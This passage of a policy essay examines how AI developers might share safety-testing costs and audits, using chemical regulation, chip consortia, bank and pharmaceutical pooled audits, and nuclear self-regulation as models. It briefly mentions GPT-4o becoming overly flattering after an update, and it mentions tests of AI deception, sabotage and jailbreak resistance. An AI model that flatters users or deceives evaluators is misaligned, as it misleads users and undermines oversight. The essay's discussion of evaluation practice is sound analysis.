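Makers of the same chemical have a similar problem. A study of whether a solvent causes cancer is useful to every company that sells the solvent, but the first company to do the study may have to pay for all of it. Governments have dealt with this by requiring safety data before a product can be sold, and by making companies that rely on another company's data pay for it.

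Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it before they can legally sell it. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell Data sharing* (2017) explains that companies registering the same substance must share data and submit one joint file on its hazards. A lead company submits the file for all of them. The rules are meant to cut costs and avoid repeating animal tests.

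A newcomer has to ask the existing companies for any study on vertebrate animals that it needs, and it may ask for other studies too. The owner has to share a study on request, and the newcomer pays part of its cost. Once a study has been on file for 12 years, later companies can use it for free.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) sets out how companies that share data divide the costs. They must list the cost of each piece of data and of running the group. No company has to pay for data it doesn't need for its own registration. If the companies can't agree on a formula, they split the costs equally. When another company joins later, the earlier ones get refunds.

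For example, three companies might pay €100,000 each for a study that costs €300,000. If a fourth company later needs the study, it pays €75,000 and each of the first three gets €25,000 back. All four have then paid €75,000, so the fourth saves nothing by waiting. It does avoid some risk, because the first three paid without knowing whether anyone would join them.

Sharing is itself expensive to administer. *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016) estimates, based on disputes ECHA had seen, that administration made up an average of about 25% of what newcomers paid, ranging from 5% to 65% in individual cases. Small companies had complained for years about unfair terms. The Commission wrote the 2016 rules because data sharing had fallen short of expectations, and it said small and medium-sized companies had suffered most.

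### How often companies fight over the bill

If negotiations fail, a newcomer can take the dispute to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which decides whether each side made every effort to reach an agreement, not whether the price is fair. If the newcomer did and the owner didn't, ECHA can let the newcomer use the data once the newcomer proves it has paid a share of the cost. This gives both sides a reason to answer letters promptly and explain their figures, and ECHA doesn't have to work out what a study is worth.

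Formal disputes are rare. Companies had brought 46 by the end of 2015, fewer than one for every hundred joint registrations. They brought 14 in 2010 and 18 in 2013, the years of two big registration deadlines, and no more than five in any other year. A third of the disputes ended without a decision, mostly because the companies settled. Newcomers won about half of the rest.

The low number of disputes may understate how much companies disagreed. Some of the disputes involved groups of more than 70 companies, and many contracts sent disagreements to a private arbitrator first. ECHA's helpdesk received almost 1,000 questions about managing these groups before the 2013 deadline. The agency couldn't tell whether companies were cooperating well or just not using the disputes procedure.

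Newcomers have since done better, winning 19 of the 23 decisions that ECHA lists from January 2019 to September 2022. Common reasons were that the group replied slowly, didn't explain its costs or didn't say enough about how it had divided them. But eight of the 19 cases closed without final permission to use the data, because the newcomer didn't prove that it had paid or because someone withdrew the dispute. ECHA's list averages about six decisions a year, while companies sent in 5,131 inquiries about registering substances in 2025 alone, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

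The procedure also takes time. JD Supra describes a case that ECHA considered premature because the newcomer filed it only 12 days after first asking for a breakdown of costs. In another decision, ECHA said companies should start negotiating six to 12 months before a deadline.

A company can submit some or all of its data separately if a joint submission would be disproportionately expensive, reveal commercially sensitive information, or rely on data it disagrees with. It then loses a discount on its fee and moves up the queue for a compliance check. ECHA recently assessed 13 files from companies that had opted out and found almost all of them non-compliant (ChemLinked, *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*, 2026). The sample is small, but it suggests that some companies opt out to avoid doing the required work as well as sharing the costs.

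REACH has been less successful at getting companies to keep their data current. By 2016, companies had still not updated 64% of the registrations they had submitted since 2008. A company needs a registration to enter the market, but it can usually keep selling with an outdated one. A later ECHA review found that companies in a joint registration don't always keep contributing to updates because they have little incentive to, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA publishes five year REACH and CLP review*.

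### Paying for data in the United States

American pesticide law lets a company start selling a product that relies on a competitor's data before the two have agreed on a price for the data. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the company that registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its data for ten years. After that, a competitor can rely on the data without permission as long as it offers to pay. The original company has a right to compensation until 15 years after it submitted the data, and then competitors can use the data for free.

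If the companies can't agree on a price, a private arbitrator sets one, and the two sides split the arbitrator's fee. EPA isn't involved, but if the newcomer won't take part in the arbitration or won't pay the award, the data's owner can ask EPA to cancel the newcomer's registration. In 2002, a federal court held that judges can also enforce these awards (ELR, *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C*).

Drexel, which sells the weedkiller atrazine, relied on Syngenta's health and safety data to register its own version instead of producing new data, according to *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*, by the law firm Taft. Drexel had to offer to pay, and the two companies went to arbitration. Taft's *Think Before You Cite* warns that newcomers who rely on existing data may commit themselves before they know the price.

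Congress first required compensation in 1972, but lawsuits then kept newcomers from registering products for years. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arbitration scheme in 1985 and described it as a compromise that the big manufacturers had worked out with groups representing the newcomers. EPA had tried and failed to find a formula for the right price. According to the court in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), Congress apparently concluded that no such formula existed and left the price to arbitrators.

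Sharing costs is difficult partly because data can be worth far more than they cost. If a $1 million study lets a competitor start selling two years earlier, half the cost may be a very small payment for what the competitor gets. In the dispute between PPG and Stauffer, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals in the United States, EPA can order companies to test a chemical. When several companies make the same chemical, one can do the testing and the rest can apply for an exemption. The exempt companies then owe the tester fair reimbursement. If they can't agree on the amount, they can ask for a hearing, after which EPA issues an order. EPA's rules start from each company's share of production, so a company that makes 60% of a chemical would normally pay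 60% of the cost of testing it. Companies often avoid the hearing by forming a group to commission the tests and agreeing on the shares in advance.

| | REACH | US pesticide law | Toxic Substances Control Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every company that needs the data | A newcomer that relies on another's data | Companies exempt from an ordered test |
| Split if they can't agree | Equal shares | Whatever the arbitrator decides | Usually by share of production |
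| Who settles disputes | ECHA, which judges efforts to agree | A private arbitrator | EPA, after a hearing |
| When payment ends | 12 years after submission | 15 years after submission | Usually 5 years after submission |

It is hard to tell how common disputes are under the two American laws, because companies mostly settle or arbitrate in private and there is no well-known public count like ECHA's.

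### What chipmakers kept to themselves

Chemicals law works because a toxicity study is a finished document that one company can hand to another. But much of what AI developers know about testing exists only in their researchers' heads. American chipmakers ran into this difficulty when they set up the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987.

Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, were losing ground to Japanese competitors and agreed to improve their manufacturing together through a consortium called SEMATECH. Each paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The federal government roughly matched their contributions, which gave SEMATECH about $200 million a year.

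This formula prevented members from free riding financially, but smacompanies paid a larger share of their sales. A company with $3 billion in sales paid the maximum, only 0.5% of its sales, while one with $50 million paid the minimum, or 2%. The cap made membership more acceptable to the largest companies, whose money and expertise SEMATECH most needed.

Getting members to share knowledge was much harder. SEMATECH's original plan was for members to develop advanced manufacturing processes together. IBM and AT&T contributed processes for making memory chips, but many members didn't want to reveal how they ran their own factories, because a better process was one of their main advantages over each other. Members also lent SEMATECH about half of its staff, but a loaned engineer could easily attend every meeting and reveal little.

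SEMATECH largely gave up on developing manufacturing processes jointly and began helping the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Its members bought many of the same machines, so they could all benefit from more reliable ones without telling each other how they used them. But some members had joined for the process research. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. The new plan also made it easier for outsiders to free ride, because equipment makers wanted to sell their improved machines to as many chipmakers as possible.

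The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by around $300 million a year. They interpreted this as members no longer duplicating each other's work. Such a cut saves money, but it would be more worrying in safety testing. A developer might cut its own tests because a shared one exists, and the two together can catch problems that one would miss.

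Federal funding ended in 1996 at SEMATECH's request, and the remaining members kept paying. Government money may therefore be most useful at the start, when companies don't yet know whether a joint project will be worth the fee.

### What an AI version would need

A law modelled on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, would first have to define when two companies need the same test. Two factories can make the same solvent, so one study covers both. But GPT and Claude are different products, and a result for one is little evidence about the other. Their makers could share the test itself, but each would have to run it on its own model.

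An open-weight model that many companies sell is the closest match to a shared chemical. If ten cloud companies offer the same model, one set of test results could cover all of them, and they could split the cost. A company that had trained the model further would need to show that the results still applied to its version.

AI developers also couldn't spend six to 12 months negotiating over each test, since they might release several models in that time. The pesticide law's approach would suit them better. A developer could use a rival's test as soon as it offered to pay, launch when it was ready, and let an arbitrator set the price later. The offer would be believable because the developer could lose permission to sell the model if it didn't pay.

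The method of dividing costs would matter most to small developers. Suppose five companies with annual sales of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion share a test that costs $10 million. With equal shares, each pays $2 million, which is 0.2% of the smallest company's sales and 0.004% of the largest's. If they divide the cost in proportion to sales, the largest pays $5 million and the smallest $100,000. A neutral accountant could collect the sales figures so the companies wouldn't have to show them to each other.

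Compensation periods of 12 or 15 years are too long for AI tests, which may be useless within a year or two. A yearly subscription would work better than a one-off fee because it would pay for new questions. It would also help with REACH's problem with updates, as long as companies that stopped paying lost access to the current test.

Money alone wouldn't get developers to contribute what they know. They could receive a discount for each test that an independent panel judged useful, though some would probably submit minor variations of old tests to get the discount. SEMATECH's experience suggests starting with things that every company needs and that reveal little about any of them, such as grading software and secure computers for running tests.

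No way of dividing costs would stop a company from releasing early, since it does so to win customers rather than to save money. The useful part of chemicals law here is the ban on selling a substance before registering it, which applies to every company. If a law made all five developers in the earlier example wait a month, none could win customers worth 5 by going first, and each would have a net gain of 2. The law would also avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement to delay. But it would bind only companies that sell in the country that passed it, and a foreign developer could still publish the weights of an untested model for anyone to download.

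## Why one company's audit rarely satisfies another

A shared audit saves work only if the companies that receive it stop doing their own. They often don't, because a company that relies on someone else's audit is still responsible for whatever that audit misses. This is the reliance problem. For example, a bank that keeps customers' records on Amazon's computers answers to its regulator if those records leak. Even if another bank has already audited Amazon, the first bank has to check whether the report covers the services it buys, whether the auditors used a standard it accepts, and whether Amazon has changed since the audit.

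### What regulators let companies rely on

Under guidelines the European Banking Authority issued in 2019, a bank can carry out a pooled audit with other customers of the same supplier, or they can appoint someone to do it for them. A bank can also use the supplier's certificates and reports, but for important services it can't rely on these alone year after year. It has to check that they cover the systems it depends on, are up to date, and test whether the supplier's controls work in practice. It must also keep the right to do its own audit. A bank that uses such reports is still responsible for the services it outsources, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

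Pooled audits were partly a compromise with the big cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not have accepted unrestricted audits by every client, according to Computer Weekly.

European medicines regulators take a similar view. Every drug manufacturer must have a "qualified person", who certifies that each batch meets the rules. If an outside auditor inspects an ingredient supplier, this person is ultimately responsible for evaluating the audit and must write an assessment that the European Medicines Agency expects authorities to be able to see. Agency guidance, reproduced by the professional association RQA, allows manufacturers to share a joint audit if they can show that it applies to the ingredients they each buy.

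UK government guidance on veterinary medicines also lets a manufacturer rely on another company's audit of a supplier only if the manufacturer's qualified person has full access to the report. Sharing only the fact that the supplier passed would be easier, but the guidance doesn't accept it. An AI developer that shared only a pass mark, in order to protect its secrets, would not meet this standard.

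### Banks that audit cloud companies together

The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, founded in 2017 by European banks, insurers and other financial firms, is probably the most successful shared audit in finance. Google Cloud reported that the group had 39 members at the time of an earlier audit, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it later grew to more than 50. The members agree on what to examine and do the fieldwork together once a year. If 50 members each did their own annual audit, the cloud company would face about one a week.

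AWS says pooling reduces costs for both sides, but there is no good public figure for the savings. Most of the praise for the group comes from the companies it audits, which prefer one audit to 50. Still, members keep taking part, and the group has grown.

Pooling audits is easier for the members because they all use the same few suppliers and work under similar rules. But a pooled audit covers only the cloud company's side. If a bank accidentally leaves a folder of customer records open to the public, even a perfect report on Amazon's data centres won't reveal it, so each bank still has to audit its own use of the cloud.

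The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, goes further by letting several institutions share a test that each is legally required to do. Regulators select important financial institutions, which must hire testers at least every three years to attack their live systems as a real intruder would. If testing a cloud company this way could disrupt its other customers or expose their data, the company can hire the testers itself, and several institutions can take part in one pooled test led by one of them.

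The law counts the pooled test as each participating bank's own test, so a bank's regulator can't reject it just because another bank directed it. But the test has to cover the important services that all the banks buy, and the number of participants has to suit its complexity. Each bank that joins can make the test longer and harder to run. The rules are too new for good public figures on how many banks have pooled a test or what they saved.

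### The library that needed custom reports

American banks tried to share audits of a much wider range of suppliers. American Express, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo launched a joint company, TruSight, in 2017 after two years of discussions. A large bank might have 10,000 to 20,000 suppliers and partners to vet, according to Banking Exchange's *Consortium takes on third-party risk*. TruSight planned to build a library of reports, starting with ones its founders had already compiled, and charge banks for each report they used.

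A shared audit of a supplier covers only part of what a bank needs. TruSight's chief executive, Abel Clark, explained in Banking Exchange's *BNY Mellon joins vendor risk consortium TruSight* that a bank has to show its regulator how it will use a supplier, as well as the risks that all the supplier's customers share. Suppose two banks buy the same software, one to plan staff holidays and the other to process payments. A four-hour failure would annoy the first bank's staff, but it could stop the second bank's customers from paying their rent. TruSight therefore let banks order extra work on top of its standard report.

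TruSight did well for a while. By January 2021 its owners, which now included BNY Mellon, had all adopted its method, and it had done a single assessment of Microsoft's cloud services for many banks, according to TruSight (2021). It completed hundreds of assessments in 2021 and delivered 60% more reports to customers than the year before. But TruSight (2022) announced that it had also introduced custom templates that year, so customers evidently still wanted different things.

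The banks sold TruSight to S&P Global at the start of 2023 for an undisclosed price. They gave no public reason, so the venture may have disappointed them, or they may just not have wanted to run a data company. S&P Global merged TruSight with its own service, which still sells shared assessments. One large bank that uses the service cut its own separate questions to suppliers by 80%, according to S&P Global's *A Bank Collaborates with Other Financial Institutions and Industry Specialists* (2025). This is a seller's account of one customer, and the remaining questions may well take more than a fifth of the work, since a standard form couldn't cover them.

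### Medicines and the anonymous audit

Drug companies founded the non-profit Rx-360 in 2009, after contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed 81 people in the United States and Europe. Some ingredient suppliers were hosting one nearly identical audit after another, while others had hardly any.

The organisers of a kickoff meeting polled the attendees, about 125 people from drug companies, suppliers, regulators and other organisations. The Gold Sheet's *Industry Supports Shared Audits But Worries About Implementation* reports that 62% would not trust an audit by another member whose name they didn't know, but 93% said their companies would trust one led by Rx-360. Asked about the main barrier to sharing audits, 49% chose inconsistent standards and practices, 37% legal issues and only 14% cost. The rest of the industry was probably more sceptical, since these people were interested enough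 to attend.

Rx-360 tried two kinds of audit sharing. *Rx-360 Audit Programs* (Lewers and Blenkinsop, 2010), a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission for its opinion, describes both. In the first, members could share audits they had already done if the company that had paid for the audit and the supplier both agreed. Each removed sensitive details, and the supplier then chose which members could read the report. In the second, an independent auditor would inspect a supplier for several members at once without telling them who the others were. Each member could decide for itself how serious a problem was, even if most of the others disagreed.

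The commission's staff raised no objection later that year, but companies still didn't rush to share audits. By 2014 Rx-360 was running 25 to 30 joint audits a year and had more than 200 shared reports available, according to *Supplier Audit Program Marks Progress* (Wechsler, 2014). Its founding chair, Martin VanTrieste, thought thousands of suppliers could benefit, but he found leading manufacturers reluctant to stop doing their own audits. Some suppliers also feared that joint audits would damage their relations with customers.

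Joint audits can save a supplier a lot of time. In a case study published by Rx-360 (2024), an unnamed supplier estimated that it saved $425,000 in 2023 because customers licensed 85 reports on its sites. The estimate assumes that each report replaced a visit that would have cost $5,000 to host, which is probably too generous. One site still hosted about 30 customer audits a year and had to turn away many other customers, some of whom bought the report because they couldn't get a visit. Those purchases gave customers information they would otherwise have lacked, but didn't save the supplier any visits.

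The case study also shows how hard it is to agree on one audit. A week before an inspection, one sponsor tried to widen its scope. At another site, the supplier and sponsors kept discussing the final report until it included the details that particular customers wanted.

Rx-360's *Audit FAQ* describes joint audits as an addition to a company's own audit programme. The auditor labels each finding only as "potentially critical" or "other", and customers then grade it by their own rules. Rx-360 now has more than 135 members, but 17 years after the group began, its *Regulatory Insights on Third-Party Audits* (2026) still calls for formal standards and official recognition for audits like Rx-360's.

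Chemical companies share audits on an easier subject, their suppliers' treatment of workers, safety and effect on the environment. Six of them, including BASF, Bayer and Henkel, founded Together for Sustainability in 2011 for this purpose. It now has more than 50 members, and by the early 2020s they had shared more than 10,000 questionnaire-based assessments and well over 1,000 site audits. A supplier can answer one questionnaire for all the members, although it is hard to say how much money this has saved.

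A blocked fire exit is the same problem for every customer, so members have little reason to want different audits. Each member still has to check a chemical's purity itself, because the purity required depends on what the member makes.

### Who would rely on an AI audit

The banks in the cloud group are customers of Amazon, the company they audit. A frontier developer would be in Amazon's position, as the company being audited. A shared audit of Claude would do little for OpenAI, which would still have to test its own models. It would mainly help the businesses that use Claude, the cloud companies that sell it and the governments that regulate it.

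Organisations would want to learn different things from an audit. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise patients' notes cares most about made-up facts, while a software company that lets Claude change its code would worry more about sabotage. A government may care most about whether Claude can help make a weapon.

Developers also set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reached the "high" level of biological risk if it gave novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Anthropic's closest threshold that year concerned significant help for people with a basic technical background, and covered obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one. Google DeepMind asked whether a model would substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

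Suppose an auditor finds that novices complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory exercise with a model's help, 40% with today's other tools and 30% with those of 2021. A developer that compares the model with today's tools would count an improvement of 20 percentage points, and one that used the older tools would count 30. If both considered 25 points dangerous, they would disagree about the model while accepting every number in the report. (I have invented the numbers, but the choice of comparison is real.)

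Rx-360's solution would work quite well here. The auditor could report what it observed and let readers apply their own thresholds. But the report wouldn't settle whether a model was safe enough to release, which many readers would want to know.

### How the settings change the score

Two careful testers can get very different results from the same model. A model with a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A tester with a small computing budget might report 10%, while one with a larger budget might report 65%. The higher figure is more relevant if a criminal can keep retrying, and the lower one is more relevant if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

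Test results also depend on how well the model can use tools. When the American government's institute tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the model did better on biology questions with specialised software than without it. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the American and British teams adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. A team with less time might have skipped these changes and concluded that the model was less capable.

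When companies relax a model's safeguards for a test, as both did in the 2025 exercise, the results are a poorer guide to what ordinary customers will see. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that many of their findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

For these reasons, companies can rely on another company's audit much more easily when it finds a danger than when it finds none. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but a clean result may only mean that the tester asked the wrong questions or gave up too soon. Yet a clean result is the one that would save other companies work, because those that can't rely on it have to look for the same danger again.

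### Why the 2025 scores don't make a ranking

OpenAI and Anthropic tested Claude differently in their 2025 evaluations, and neither company meant its scores as a ranking. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering. Anthropic turned reasoning off for Claude in its main set of simulated conversations, while o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models. This setting could change the results, since OpenAI found that Claude resisted better in one jailbreak test with reasoning on. A score for Claude Opus 4 in one company's report therefore can't be compared directly with a score in the other's.

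Anthropic's average scores also depended heavily on the 250 starting instructions it gave its testing agent. Bowman and colleagues called the instructions "fairly arbitrary" and wrote that the absolute scores had no meaning, although clear differences between models generally reflected real differences in behaviour. Using more instructions about financial fraud and fewer about delusions could have changed every model's average.

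Other problems affected some tests much more than others. Anthropic put its instructions for using tools in the conversation text instead of using the method built into OpenAI's API. Bowman and colleagues thought the resulting errors made little difference to the findings on flattery and misuse, but made the complicated deception scenarios harder to interpret. OpenAI left out some of its usual tests of whether models keep secrets because the two companies' models handle developers' instructions differently.

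A customer choosing between Claude and GPT could still have learned something from the reports, such as which kinds of request to test before buying. But it would have had to run those tests on its own set-up, just as a bank has to check its own cloud settings.

### Results that go out of date

Rx-360's joint audits stay valid for about three years, but an AI test may be out of date before its results are published. By the time the 2025 reports appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, which it found much better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and moderately better at avoiding flattery. Anthropic had also changed its models' standing instructions to reduce flattery further.

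A model can also change without getting a new name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the model had become far too eager to please, and withdrew the update within days. An audit of GPT-4o from a month earlier would have been wrong about how much the updated model flattered users.

A change to a model may make only some audit results obsolete. New standing instructions can change how flattering a model's answers are, but probably not how much information about viruses the model contains. More training could affect both. An audit would be easier to rely on if it identified the exact version tested and listed the changes that would require a new test. The developer would then have to tell everyone relying on the report when it made such a change.

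A shared audit would also have to fit into the 30 days that recent proposals allow before release. Rx-360 says it can rarely speed up a joint audit, because it must get all the sponsors to agree on the details while keeping their names confidential. AI developers would need to settle the scope, methods and contracts long before a model was ready, and leave only the testing for the last month.

### Progress towards common standards

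After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wanted standardised testing software and thought the American and British government institutes were well placed to help. Some of this software already existed, including Inspect, a free testing program that the British institute released in 2024 and that companies, governments and academics now use. Two testers with Inspect can run the same task in the same way, but they can still choose different prompts, tools and amounts of computing power.

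There has been more progress on how to test and report results. In December 2025 a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce published AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency that outside assessments need. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on designing, running and reporting automated tests of language models. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits, ranging from a short inspection with limited access to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. Readers could use an audit's level to judge how much to trust a report that found no problems.

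Developers have agreed much less on how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign its safety chapter to test their models for severe risks and report the results to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. But each company still defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. The White House accord likewise leaves each company to write its own minimum standards. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could write common standards, but it isn't known to have published any.

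A description of each test is probably the easiest thing to standardise. It would record the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Developers could agree on this without agreeing on a threshold, and it would reveal few secrets about a model already on sale. A second company could then see which parts of a test it needed to repeat. It could probably skip the test altogether only if a regulator accepted the shared result as the company's own, as European law now does for banks.

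## Membership, enforcement and control of the shared body

A shared testing body can have funding, lawyers' approval and an agreed set of tests, and still do little good. Careless companies may join to improve their reputation, the most dangerous companies may stay out, or the largest members may write rules that mainly burden newcomers. The chemical and nuclear industries both set up voluntary safety programmes after disasters, with very different results.

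### Why a voluntary body attracts the wrong members

Suppose membership of a safety body is worth $10 million a year to an AI developer, because customers and officials trust members more. Following the body's rules would cost a careless developer $12 million a year, but a careful one only $3 million, because it already does most of what the rules require.

If nobody checks, the careless developer joins, ignores the rules and gains the full $10 million. The careful developer is tempted to do the same, since ignoring the rules would save it $3 million. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems, which economists call adverse selection (bad companies join to look good) and moral hazard (members stop trying once they are in). If outsiders notice that members ignore the rules, membership becomes worth less to everyone.

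If the body checks strictly, the careful developer still gains $7 million by joining, but the careless one would lose $2 million, so it stays out. The body then tests the companies that least need testing.

The careless developer will join and follow the rules only if staying out costs it more than $2 million a year, perhaps because insurers refuse to cover it or a regulator inspects it more often. A voluntary body can rarely impose such a cost itself, partly because competitors that jointly punish an outsider risk breaking antitrust law.

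### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

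The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but didn't require specific results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association hadn't expelled any company for falling short.

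*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

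King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of methanol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit in a given year for its size and industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. The score measures how cleanly a company runs its plants, regardless of what they make.

Companies with dirtier plants than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so members weren't all trying to hide something. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990.

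Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members, relative to their lines of business. This result is less certain, because the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That check is also limited, since it relies on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme didn't make its members improve any faster.

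The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and required members to follow a security programme with third-party checks, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

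A similar study of an AI consortium would be hard to do. King and Lenox had figures for members and non-members because the law required both to report the same chemicals, but AI has no common measure of that kind.

### Why nuclear operators listen to their watchdog

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Like Responsible Care, it is voluntary and the industry pays for it, but INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect its members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The country hasn't had another accident on the scale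 of Three Mile Island, though INPO isn't the only reason.

INPO's influence probably depended on more than peer pressure, which is the best-known explanation for it. Claims Journal (2010) describes INPO as a group that focuses on sharing safety knowledge and on criticism among peers. But the chemical association also used peer pressure, trying to embarrass lagging members in front of other executives.

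One difference is that nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator in the country has to contribute. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Reddy argues in an essay on insurance and AI that this gave each operator a stake in how safely the others ran their plants.

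Insurers also use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO can also call in the regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, after which the NRC could do its own inspection, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

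Commentators disagree about which of these matters most. Devanney credits shared liability and thinks little of the NRC's inspectors, while King and Lenox emphasise the regulator. American reactors have had both throughout INPO's existence, so its record can't show which matters more.

INPO also had an easier job than an AI body would. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Safer plants made more money, too. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and MIT research from 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An AI developer similarly benefits from learning that its model makes up facts, because customers dislike that, but it earns much less from learning that its model could help someone make a weapon.

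After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the White House commission on the disaster, said the commission might recommend a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety the next year, but put it inside its main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute.

Even INPO is struggling to attract newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have had little reason to worry about insuring one. They may well join later, but INPO developed its methods around large conventional plants, and start-ups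 tend to regard it as more bureaucracy.

### What AI developers have instead

A disaster at one of the few leading AI developers would probably hurt the rest, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety. But no law makes OpenAI, for example, pay for an accident at xAI, and the chemical companies' shared reputation wasn't enough to make them care about each other's safety.

Insurers can't yet play the role in AI that they play in nuclear power. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that they have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers could help enforce audits by requiring them, but they need credible audits before they can price the risk. The Price-Anderson Act got around a similar difficulty by making nuclear operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool.

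AI developers also have no equivalent of the NRC, and they don't need a federal licence to release a model in the United States. The Illinois audit law comes closest to backing audits with a regulator, but it doesn't take effect until January 2028. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to publish summaries of their audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

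The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent of INPO or the chemical association. In mid-2025 it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, to publicly acknowledge the models' risks, and to publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. Applicants must also support outside research, help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years, and have a safety review process that can delay a release.

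These conditions would keep out a company that took no interest in safety. But like the chemical codes, they mostly concern documents and processes. They don't require a member's models to pass any test, so a company could meet them all and still release a dangerous model.

The conditions also suit large companies. A start-up may be unable to prove that it can build frontier models, or unwilling to promise three years of funding. Musk's xAI was large enough but wasn't a member in July 2026. No Chinese developer was among the six members either. The Forum would find it hard to invite DeepSeek or Moonshot now, because it is helping its members detect distillation and Anthropic accuses both companies of copying Claude.

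Outsiders aren't necessarily more dangerous than members; in the chemical industry, the dirtier companies tended to join. But the Forum selects its members by what they can build today, and outsiders catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If so, a danger that the Forum's members find and deal with this winter could appear by summer in a model that anyone can download.

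### The Gujarat experiment

Even a body with all the right members needs auditors who report what they find. The best evidence on how to get such auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

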